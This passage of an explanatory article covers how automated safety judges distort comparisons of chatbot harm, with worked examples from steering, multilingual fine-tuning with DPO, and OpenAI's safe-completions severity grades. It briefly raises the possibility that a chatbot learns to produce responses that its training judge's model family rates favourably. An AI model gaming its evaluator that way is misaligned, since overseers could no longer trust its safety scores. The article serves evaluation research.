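| Count them as safe | 40% | 20% |
| Leave them out | 40% | 40% |

The first row shows that the steered chatbot produces half as much harmful text, but switching the chatbot off would reduce harm even more. The second row shows that the chatbot is no safer when it does answer. Neither row is enough alone, so researchers should report the shares of harmful, harmless and broken answers separately. They should also test ordinary requests, because steering that breaks half of the answers to harmful requests may break many useful answers too.

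Judges may also score broken text unpredictably. Llama Guard 3 tends to rate even a blank response as unsafe after an unsafe prompt, so with that judge the steering could make the chatbot look worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* notes that Circuit Breakers, a well-known defence, trains chatbots to reply to unsafe requests with meaningless text. The researchers did not test judges on such text, but they expect that it could make the judges' errors worse.

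### Fine-tuning when the judges disagree

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested safety training in dozens of languages. They took chatbots already trained to follow instructions and fine-tuned them on refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

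To check this judge, they had Llama Guard 4 and Llama 3.3 70B assess about 2,500 responses to harmful prompts from all three stages of training. Agreement with the main judge was moderate, with Cohen's kappas of 0.40 and 0.46. The main judge was stricter and often counted partly compliant answers as harmful when the other two did not. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of harmful responses from the original chatbot to the final version.

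| Chatbot and test prompts | Main judge | Llama Guard 4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, HarmBench | −8.4 | −13.1 | −6.5 |
| Apertus 8B, WildGuard | −9.8 | −8.0 | −8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | −13.7 | −10.7 | −17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildGuard | −9.6 | −7.0 | −10.0 |

All three judges' scores show a large reduction every time, which is good evidence that the full training made the chatbots safer. The size of the reduction is much less certain, because one judge's estimate in the first row is twice another's.

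Even the direction of a smaller change is unreliable. For Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench, the DPO stage raised the harmful share by 0.5 points according to the main judge and 0.4 according to Llama 3.3 70B, but lowered it by 0.4 according to Llama Guard 4. On the WildGuard prompts, the share rose under all three judges, but by 0.1 points under the main judge, 2.1 under Llama 3.3 70B and 7.3 under Llama Guard 4. Depending on the judge, a researcher deciding whether to keep the DPO stage could conclude that it was harmless or that it made the model much less safe.

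Llama Guard 4's kappa with the main judge also fell, from 0.53 for the original chatbots to 0.35 after fine-tuning and 0.27 after DPO. Training may have changed the judges' error rates, but kappa can also fall just because harmful responses become rarer. For example, if two judges each classify 90% of harmful and 90% of harmless responses correctly, and their errors are unrelated, their kappa is 0.63 when 40% of responses are harmful and 0.25 when 5% are. The researchers included extra responses that the main judge had flagged, which may have reduced this effect, but finding the cause would require human labels.

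The two Llama models were a good choice of second judges because GPT-OSS, which is from the same family as the main judge, had labelled the response pairs for the DPO training. A chatbot could therefore have learned to give responses that this family of judges in particular rates favourably. The check with the Llama judges makes this unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

### OpenAI's severity grades

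An intervention might also make a chatbot's failures less serious without making them rarer. A flagged share would miss this, so OpenAI graded severity directly when it tested a training method called safe completions. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier training taught chatbots either to answer a request fully or to refuse it. The new method rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. For a question about how car thieves work, for example, a chatbot can give a broad overview but not usable instructions. The reward for each response is

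reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and more serious violations get a lower safety score.

To assess the results, a reasoning model graded how harmful each response was, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The grades (negligible, low, moderate or high) combine how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. A response is graded "high" if it could cause severe harm in the worst case or if it is very likely to cause moderate harm.

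OpenAI compared GPT-5 Thinking, trained with safe completions, with the older o3, trained to refuse. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were graded moderate or high in harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These percentages cover only responses that an automated grader had already labelled unsafe, so they could improve even if severe harm didn't fall. Suppose an old model gives 10 unsafe responses, 4 of them severe, and a new one gives 20, also with 4 severe. The severe share falls from 40% to 20%, but the number of severe responses stays the same. But GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe responses than o3 on the biology prompts. If the grades are right, moderate and high harm fell by more than 65% in total.

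It is harder to establish whether the grades are right. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, and safe completions also change the style of responses by adding warnings, explanations and alternatives. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that an apology alone could make a response look safer to many judges. A grader might similarly underrate the harm in an answer that comes with careful warnings. If the first grader missed the harm altogether, the answer would be left out of the severity comparison. Yuan and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and again found milder failures with safe completions. This rules out other differences between the models as an explanation, but not the difference in style.

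Human ratings support the direction of the result. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers per comparison rated responses as unsafe, borderline unsafe, borderline safe or safe. They rated 90% of GPT-5's responses safe or borderline safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and rated half as many of GPT-5's responses clearly unsafe. Among the responses rated unsafe or borderline unsafe, the clearly unsafe share was therefore roughly a quarter lower for GPT-5 than for o3.

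This drop is much smaller than the one in the biology grades. The prompts were different, so both results may be correct. The reviewers also used a different scale, on which "unsafe" could describe both a minor crime and a mass poisoning, so we can't tell from their ratings how often the four-level grades match human judgements of severity. To support the comparison directly, biology experts would need to grade a sample of responses from both models on OpenAI's four levels, without knowing which model wrote each one.

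### What a sound comparison needs

The most important step is to collect human labels for responses from every version of the chatbot. The sample should be random and include responses that the judge passed, since harm that the judge missed won't appear in a sample of flagged responses.

These labels can be used in several ways. The researcher can simply compare the harmful shares that people find, or estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each version and apply the correction. A third method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to reduce sampling error:

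estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (judge's share overall − judge's share in the sample)

If the judge flags a larger share of responses in the sample than overall, the sample probably happens to contain a larger share of harmful responses, so the formula lowers the estimate. The researcher chooses λ (lambda) to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is poor, λ is near zero and the judge's scores have little effect on the estimate.

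In the fine-tuning example, suppose people label 200 random responses from each version and the judge scores a very large number. The 95% margins of error on the difference in harm would be approximately:

| Method | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±10 |
| Judge's share, corrected with separate error rates | ±11 |
| PPI++ | ±7 |

The correction does slightly worse than ignoring the judge because the judge performs so poorly on the new style. Even PPI++ could easily miss a real improvement of 5 points. Halving any of these margins requires about four times as many labels.

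Labelling every version is expensive and not always necessary. Fiedler suggests reporting Youden's J for each model and the difference between them. If the confidence interval for that difference excludes zero, the models should not share error rates. An interval that includes zero is weaker evidence that they can. For Mistral Large on the mathematics questions, the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.02, which is compatible with no difference or a very large one. Once a team has shown that a judge is stable across a particular set of models, though, it can reasonably reuse the error rates in later tests of those models.

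A person or program should check coherence separately, looking only for empty, repetitive or meaningless text. The harm judge shouldn't also do this check, because gibberish and a polite refusal can both get low harm scores.

If training or a search used a judge's scores, the final test needs a different judge, preferably from another family of models, that also played no part in selecting the training data or choosing the best version. The second judge may still make the same mistakes as the first. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right only 17% of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong, and agreement between judges did not reliably mean that they were correct. A second judge can help reveal problems, but people still need to label a sample of responses, including some on which both judges agree.
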